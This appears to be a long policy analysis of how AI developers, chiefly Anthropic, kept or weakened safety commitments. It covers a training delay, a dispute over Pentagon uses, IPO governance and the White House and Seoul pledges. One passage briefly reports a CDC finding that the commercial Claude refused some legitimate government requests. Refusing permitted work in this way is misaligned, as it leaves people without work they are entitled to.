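The new policy soon faced a test over its threshold for automated research. Since April, that threshold has mainly depended on whether the overall pace of AI progress doubles. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year, measured in effective compute, doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement. Part of the increase must plausibly come from AI doing the research. In July, Anthropic added that a steady or slowing pace would not meet the threshold, even if progress would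 have been far slower without AI.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's models as of 15 July, a week after that change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the review, concluded from its public version that the models had already crossed it.

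*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what happened next through Anthropic's filings with the US financial regulator. By METR's calculation, figures in the private Risk Report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of double, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

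This partly supports the argument about honesty, since Anthropic declared a threshold met before it had to. But a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to be candid with investors, and the declaration obliged Anthropic to do fairly little. The declaration does not appear to have triggered a delay under the appendix. OpenAI had announced Astra by then, so Anthropic would have struggled to show that no rival was close. To meet the other condition, it would have needed strong evidence about every close rival's safeguards.

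On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

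Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic was also under heavy criticism. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a statement about the company's risk-taking, published 12 days earlier, with more than 1,000 signatories. Whatever the motive, Anthropic could afford a delay of this length, and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. This weakens the claim that a developer cannot slow down alone, at least for a few weeks, though a developer might not be able to afford a pause of a year.

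Amodei also wants a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, still current on 2 December, requires neither the 14-day wait nor the six-week delay, so the company can end both at any time.

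## Anthropic's refusal of two military uses

In one week of February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in two ways, and the US government cut it off. The same leaders weakened one promise and kept another within days, while most other things about the company stayed the same, so comparing the two makes it easier to see what protected the promise they kept.

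### The two limits and what came before them

Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human. Both limits were in a military usage policy that companies supplying Claude to the Pentagon had to accept. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy had always contained them. The limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

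A clause like this binds the customer, but it became a commitment by Anthropic when Amodei said publicly that the company would not supply Claude without it. After that, anyone could check whether Anthropic signed a contract without the limits.

Anthropic had already loosened many of its other rules for governments. In June 2024 it announced that selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but said its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations would still apply. By January 2026 its military policy allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove every remaining restriction, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them.

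Anthropic may have dropped some of its limits because it learned they were too strict. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, so safeguards designed for the public could get in the way of legitimate government work. But there seems to be no similar evidence that the ban on cyber operations was a mistake. Anthropic gave up most of its other limits to keep an important customer, and these two remained.

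### From the demand to the ban

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used a version of Claude built for national security since March 2025. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In the autumn it told Anthropic that Claude had to be available to it "for all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include similar wording in every contract for AI services.

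Amodei had different reasons for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered current AI too unreliable to control them. He thought such weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, and had offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable.

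Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it, or he might obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

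Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

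Anthropic and the Pentagon did not reach a deal. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the letter covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon and so left most customers unaffected. He offered the military Claude at nominal cost for as long as the transition took.

The Pentagon's position was defensible, because an elected government, unlike a supplier, answers to courts and voters for how it uses force. Amodei accepted that the government should make military decisions, and said he was ruling out two broad kinds of use rather than seeking a say in operations. The Pentagon could also have bought from another supplier, as he had suggested, without punishing Anthropic.

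### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement reflected two of OpenAI's principles, a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. These stated principles are close to Anthropic's limits, but the terms OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, the wording Anthropic had refused.

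Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that critics thought OpenAI's agreement with the military left broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's offices. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, reported in *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* that Altman then said the company would amend the deal so that the military could not "intentionally" use its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentionally" may matter a lot, because one of Anthropic's concerns was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

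In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the tone and said the message did not reflect his considered views.

### Two lawsuits, two results

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | Law on military procurement (section 3252) | Federal supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
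| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Latest step | Government expected to fight the ruling | Anthropic asked for a rehearing, 13 October |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company and had no real reason to expect sabotage. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, and later discussed using its new Mythos model for cybersecurity. Lin permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration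 illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported.

The Washington court read the 2018 law more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the military will need new versions. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to meet the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

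The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems for now. In September, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the move to other suppliers was nearly complete. By 20 November, the appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that the full court would probably take it. Since 2018, the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

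### What the refusal cost and brought in

The agreement Anthropic put at risk was small for a company of its size. It was worth $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if spread evenly. In February, Anthropic said its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the agreement accounted for less than 1% of it. According to Amodei, Anthropic had already given up a larger sum, "several hundred million dollars", by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

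Hegseth's threat put much more at stake. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and both sell cloud services to the military. If the government had enforced his announcement literally, they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic made that estimate while seeking an emergency order, and the court described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". The actual loss was probably well below the top of Anthropic's range, since the San Francisco court paused the wider ban within a month.

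The refusal also attracted customers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts within days, and PauseAI reported that a petition to boycott ChatGPT had gathered more than 2.5 million signatures. Neither figure is a good measure of revenue, because many people who download an app never pay for it and Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses. By April, its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion. Demand for its coding tools probably explains much more of that growth than the dispute does, but the refusal clearly did not do the company severe damage.

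Even after Anthropic gave up the Pentagon as a customer, the government had other ways to hurt it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not regain access until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as part of what amounts to a licensing system. The order may have had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute, since OpenAI also limited the release of a model at the government's request that summer, but it shows how much power the government still had over Anthropic.

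### Why this promise held

One possible reason is that Anthropic had promised not to do something, so it could keep its word by not signing. Governing parties kept most of their pledges of this kind. But Google's weapons pledge, which it dropped a year earlier, was also a promise not to do something, and so was the pause commitment.

Part of the promise was also easy to check. Outsiders could not see how the military used Claude, but they could see whether Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by the deadline. A promise to pause is harder to check because it depends on how the developer interprets its own test results, and few people outside the field would notice if the developer changed it.

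By late February, the press had covered the negotiations for weeks, and giving in would also have damaged Anthropic's reputation with staff who had joined it and customers who had chosen its products because of its stance on safety. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic, so some of the people it competes to hire sympathized with its position. There is less direct evidence of what Anthropic's own employees would have done if it had backed down.

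The contract's small size made refusing easier but cannot fully explain the refusal, because Amodei had heard the wider threat two days earlier. He may have expected the courts to block the designation, and Anthropic immediately said it was not legally sound.

The most convincing difference between the promises is how much each could harm Anthropic's main business. Anthropic lost one customer and got into a legal fight by refusing the Pentagon, but it could go on training and selling better models. A long pause would have stopped that work while its rivals continued. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan defended dropping the pause by saying it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". He could have said the same about the military limits, since OpenAI took Anthropic's place within hours. Anthropic kept those limits anyway, so its leaders seem to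 have accepted the argument about rivals only where keeping a promise that rivals hadn't made would have left the company behind.

Bargaining probably mattered too. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two it considered essential, like the radical-right parties that gave way on economic policy but not on immigration. It told the Pentagon that removing those two would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

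### Was the stand partial or convenient?

PauseAI credited Anthropic with holding its two limits but considered them the minimum to expect from any AI company. It argued that the promise Anthropic dropped that week was the one that might have slowed the race to build dangerous AI. The Conversation's *From oversight to coercion* (2026) called the refusal an "apparent stand" and noted that the military was still using Claude to select bombing targets in Iran a week after the ban.

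The limits were narrow. They did not protect foreigners from mass surveillance, and they allowed the military to use Claude in choosing targets as long as a human remained involved. They may not have been absolute either. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits.

Anthropic kept its promise. It had never promised to keep Claude out of war, and Amodei said it had never objected to a particular military operation. Calling the refusal convenient relies too much on hindsight, because Hegseth made his threats before it and the new customers came only afterward. A company mainly concerned with its income could have accepted a compromise like OpenAI's.

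The criticism about the pause is harder to answer. Keeping its commitment on military uses does not make up for Anthropic weakening its commitment to pause, particularly if the commitment to pause covered the greater danger. The Pentagon dispute also did not require Anthropic to rewrite its safety policy that week.

The limit on autonomous weapons may also be harder to keep next time. Amodei defended it mainly by arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough, and Anthropic is working to make its models more reliable.

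## Anthropic's ownership and its stock market listing

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms while it was still a private company. On 19 November 2026 its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. McQue (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics expect the listing to test whether the company still puts safety ahead of commercial success. Anthropic has tried to prepare for this with an unusual legal structure, which protects its purpose well from investors who might want to abandon it, but much less well from company leaders who might want to do the same.

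### Five classes of shares

Anthropic now has five classes of stock, and only Class A was on sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of seven directors | No |
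| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the other four directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the new founders' share was meant to shield them from shareholder pressure. It should do so, since Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote.

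If most of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. This would slow down a hostile buyer.

The founders have therefore gained power over the company just as it raised a lot of outside money. The Five Star Movement's leaders similarly strengthened their own position shortly before they entered government.

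### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. It explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance shareholders' interests against the public's. The trust has five seats. Anthropic (2026) says trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

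The trust had four trustees when Anthropic listed. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the US central bank, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

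*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left it to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees who might want a job at the company later have a reason not to annoy its managers, though this one move does not show that the trust is too close to the company.

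The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says that one of those four choices needs additional approval, so the trust can fill only three seats by itself. The trust has had the right to a board majority since February 2026, but it lacked one for much of the year. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, notes that a director in one of the trust's seats resigned in May and had not been replaced by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so for about five months Dario Amodei could have won a vote that split along those lines. There is no sign that such a vote took place, but the vacancy weakened the trust's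 safeguard without any change to the rules.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trust authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. Both may be right, because the trust can act through the directors it elects. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to give the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

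According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust's original terms let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the size of that majority was to grow over time. The terms also let the trustees agree changes with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

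Anthropic first published the trust agreement in October 2026, when it filed the agreement with its prospectus. The listing has therefore made the trust's terms easier to check. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. He expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to matter most after that.

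If he is right, employees may decide whether the trust can restrain the founders. They have little reason to side with the trust. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, when many of them hoped to sell shares. Anthropic's employees also lose their special voting stock if they join a competitor, even in protest.

### What directors owe, and who can sue them

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus as first filed, the company's status as a public benefit corporation requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

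Delaware law does not rank these interests. Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some people of sound judgment would approve it. Courts will therefore seldom overturn their decisions. The law allows directors to put safety before profit but does little to require it.

That freedom can still matter in a takeover. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors had to accept, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

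Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so people harmed by the company's AI cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own, alone or together, 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price on 20 November, about 22,500 Anthropic shares were worth $2 million, so many investment funds could meet the requirement. The trust probably can't enforce the duty this way, because its single share has no economic value, but it can replace directors. Anthropic has no charity as its parent, so state attorneys general lack the grounds to intervene that they had when OpenAI restructured.

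A company can stop being a public benefit corporation by amending its charter. Unless the charter requires more, the amendment needs approval from the board and a majority of shareholder votes. The founders already have that majority, so the trust's directors would be the main obstacle.

Delaware law requires Anthropic to report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, and Anthropic has promised to do so every year. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures progress towards five goals, including that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and ends with comments from the trust. The company chose the goals and judges its own progress, so the trustees' comments probably deserve the most attention.

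### Money from suppliers

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the listing, excluding some extra shares sold by the banks. Neither has a general vote, so their influence comes from contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contracts filed with the prospectus. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends partly on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes instead of cash as rent for chips.

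These terms could create funding pressure without mentioning safety. If a long pause reduced Anthropic's revenue, the company might miss a target and lose money it was counting on. This could happen without Google objecting to the pause, just as the European Central Bank did not have to tell Greece which promises to drop. Zinner rightly cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

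The listing has made Anthropic less dependent on these funders for now. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale held alongside it. Google and the chipmaker AMD paid $12.5 billion of this, replacing funding they had promised on conditions that Anthropic no longer has to meet. Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. These sums would cover the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year from 30 September about three times over, whereas Greece's government had no comparable reserves in 2015.

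Over the longer term, however, Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Its reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier. That is $68 billion at an annual rate. Anthropic can pay for everything it has ordered only if revenue keeps growing fast, and a pause of a year or two could prevent that growth.

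### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic's dealings with Gulf investors show the pressure to raise money more clearly. CNBC reported in 2024 that the company had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi later invested in the company.

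Amodei acknowledged that the money would probably enrich dictators and that the prospect of further investment could give their governments some soft power over the company. But he wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on", and he thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without the region's huge amount of capital.

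Anthropic had not published a promise to refuse such money, so this was not erosion as defined here. But Amodei argued that the company could not accept a restraint its rivals did not share. Anthropic's reasoning was similar when it dropped its pause commitment seven months later.

### What Anthropic told investors, and what it pledged

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz found the discussion of these risks brief and thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic said that it would not slow frontier AI development on its own, that using AI to improve AI was central to its business, and that it expected to lose to rivals if it failed at this.

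Mowshowitz worries about AI risk far more than most investors do, and a company selling shares has good reason to sound ordinary. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic chose on its own to delay training its next model. Its leaders may be more willing to slow down than they told investors. That would be reassuring, but shareholders still bought shares in a company that had promised them very little restraint.

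Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $75 billion at the closing price on 20 November. The fund will give money to charities and may directly help people who lose their jobs to AI. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

The founders' pledge reduces what they personally gain from growth, although a founder with about 240 million shares would still keep about $4 billion worth. It leaves their power intact, because their special share keeps its votes however much other stock they give away. Rijo also found that Amodei votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities cannot revoke. Both pledges are about who gets the money, so Anthropic could honour them in full and still weaken all its safety rules.

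### More staff and fewer allies

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. The company now has more than 5,000 staff. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September and warned that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. On the day of the listing, he spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves.

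Several prominent safety researchers outside the company have also turned against it. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic answered that it wants a "race to the top on safety", in which developers compete to be careful, and that it remains true to its vision. Zachary Robinson, a departing trustee, had earlier said, in Anthropic's own announcement, that the company's commitment to safety endured as it grew.

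A few former employees can't be assumed to represent 5,000 people. The break with outside allies is also hard to interpret. Anthropic may have changed, but it also now builds some of the most capable models in the world, and someone who thinks nobody should build such models would have turned against it even if it had kept every promise. The company's decision in July to stop giving every cleared employee the full Risk Report is better evidence of administrative pressure. The company said it did this partly because it had grown.

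Culture also affects formal governance because employees now hold their own class of votes. Those votes may offer less protection as the people who joined because of safety become a smaller share of the staff.

### Earlier companies with a mission

Few public benefit corporations have listed shares, and all are much smaller than Anthropic. Three better-known cases suggest how a listing can affect a company's promises, though none closely resembles Anthropic.

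Etsy, an online market for handmade goods, went public in April 2015 with a certificate from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental conduct. Its founders had no controlling vote. After its shares fell, activist investors demanded changes in 2017. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff. Late that year it gave up the certificate, because keeping it would have required becoming a public benefit corporation. It kept some of its social aims, and in 2019 it began offsetting the carbon emissions from its deliveries. Anthropic's founders are much better protected against this kind of pressure from investors.

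Google's founders were also protected when they listed the company in 2004, because special shares kept them in control. The prospectus included the motto "Don't be evil". Larry Page and Sergey Brin still had just over half the votes in Google's parent company when Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, so outside shareholders could not have forced that decision. This is the more worrying precedent for Anthropic, because founders with a secure majority can change their minds.

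Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, listed as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation in 2021. So a listed company can take on new duties with its shareholders' approval. But Veeva was profitable, and investors had to give up little for its stated purpose of making its customers' industries more productive and creating good jobs.

### What drift would look like

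Anthropic's shares have traded for little more than two weeks, far too short a time to show whether the listing has changed the company. Its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. Two days later, Anthropic announced the six-week training delay. This shows that a falling share price does not immediately stop the company from accepting a delay, but it had just raised more money than it could quickly spend.

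How the delay ends may be more informative. It would be a bad sign if Anthropic resumed training on schedule without explaining what had improved. Over the next few years, other signs of drift would be a weaker safety policy soon after a missed revenue target, a trust seat left empty for months, or an amendment that made the trust easier to overrule. Evidence against drift would have to involve a sacrifice by Anthropic. The clearest evidence would be the trust's directors voting to stop something profitable that the founders wanted to do, and the founders letting the decision stand.

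## How well companies kept the promises they made together

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote most of their safety promises separately, so differences between their records may reflect differences between the promises. Companies have also made several promises jointly, which makes it possible to compare how well a technology giant and a start-up kept the same promise. So far, these comparisons rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves.

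### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on their models' abilities and safety. Finally, they promised to study AI's risks to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

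The White House said the companies would start keeping their promises immediately, and the companies intended to continue until laws covered the same issues. The White House did not set up any way to check whether they did.

The next joint promise came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a frontier safety policy before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the policy, the company had to define the point at which a model's risk would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below that threshold. If it could not, it promised not to develop or release the model. The Seoul text was therefore a joint pause commitment, although each company chose its own threshold.

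### How 16 companies scored on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original text. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions, well below the agreement on whether political parties had kept their pledges. They resolved their disagreements with their co-authors. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement, since the companies had promised things like "protecting children" without saying what that required.

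The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The study's results section gives 22.9%, but the average could not exceed 21%, because none of the other five companies met more than two of the three indicators.) A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. The low average of 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because such rewards do little good unless people know about them.

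Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. That figure is inflated because half of the companies did not make models that produce either, but received credit anyway. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real resources or authority. This fits the expectation that promises that demand little of a company last longer than those that demand more, though the study measured evidence of action, not how much each action demanded.

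The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the extra two months probably explain little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Several later signers mostly did not build advanced models, so a promise to guard model weights was less relevant to them. However, Inflection signed early and scored only 37%.

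The study can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models for dangers before July 2023, so they would have earned some of these points without making the promises.

### What the Seoul signatories published

Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories published a policy. Stelling and colleagues name six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. They put the other two, IBM and Samsung, in neither group. The six lapses are unusually clear because the companies had promised to publish a specific document by a set date. Mistral and Z.ai still had no policy in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline.

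Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia all published, and most of the companies that didn't were much smaller. A large company probably attracts more attention if it fails to publish.

Some of the published policies left out things the signatories had promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the policies, but not in those of Cohere, Naver or Nvidia. But 11 policies cover the security of model weights, on which most companies had published nothing by the end of 2024. The Seoul deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish at least some of the missing documents.

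In their December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 policies from 0 to 100%, giving equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises responsibility for them. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (both 18%), and xAI and Nvidia (both 16%). Magic, Naver and Cohere scored 11% or less.

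The scores are low partly because the criteria come from much older industries. It may be fairer to compare each policy with the best that AI companies have already done. A policy that matched the best existing one on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

Companies scored lowest on the part of the Seoul promise about pausing development. All 12 had agreed not to develop a model whose risks they could not control, but no company scored above 50% on whether its policy clearly required a halt in that situation, and eight scored 25% or less. Anthropic scored 50% for the 2025 version of its policy, before it withdrew its promise to pause.

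These scores measure what a policy says, so a company could score well even if it set a threshold far too high or ignored its policy altogether. The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's policy, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

xAI shows how far a policy and a company's conduct can diverge. It had only a draft ready in February 2025. In July it released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety report, although it had promised to share test results. Grok 4's abilities in cyberattacks exceeded a threshold in the draft. The final policy, published in August, no longer contained that threshold. xAI had also replaced a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give some of them fuller versions of its publications. It had much less of the AI market than OpenAI or Google at the time, so this erosion is hard to blame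 on market power.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

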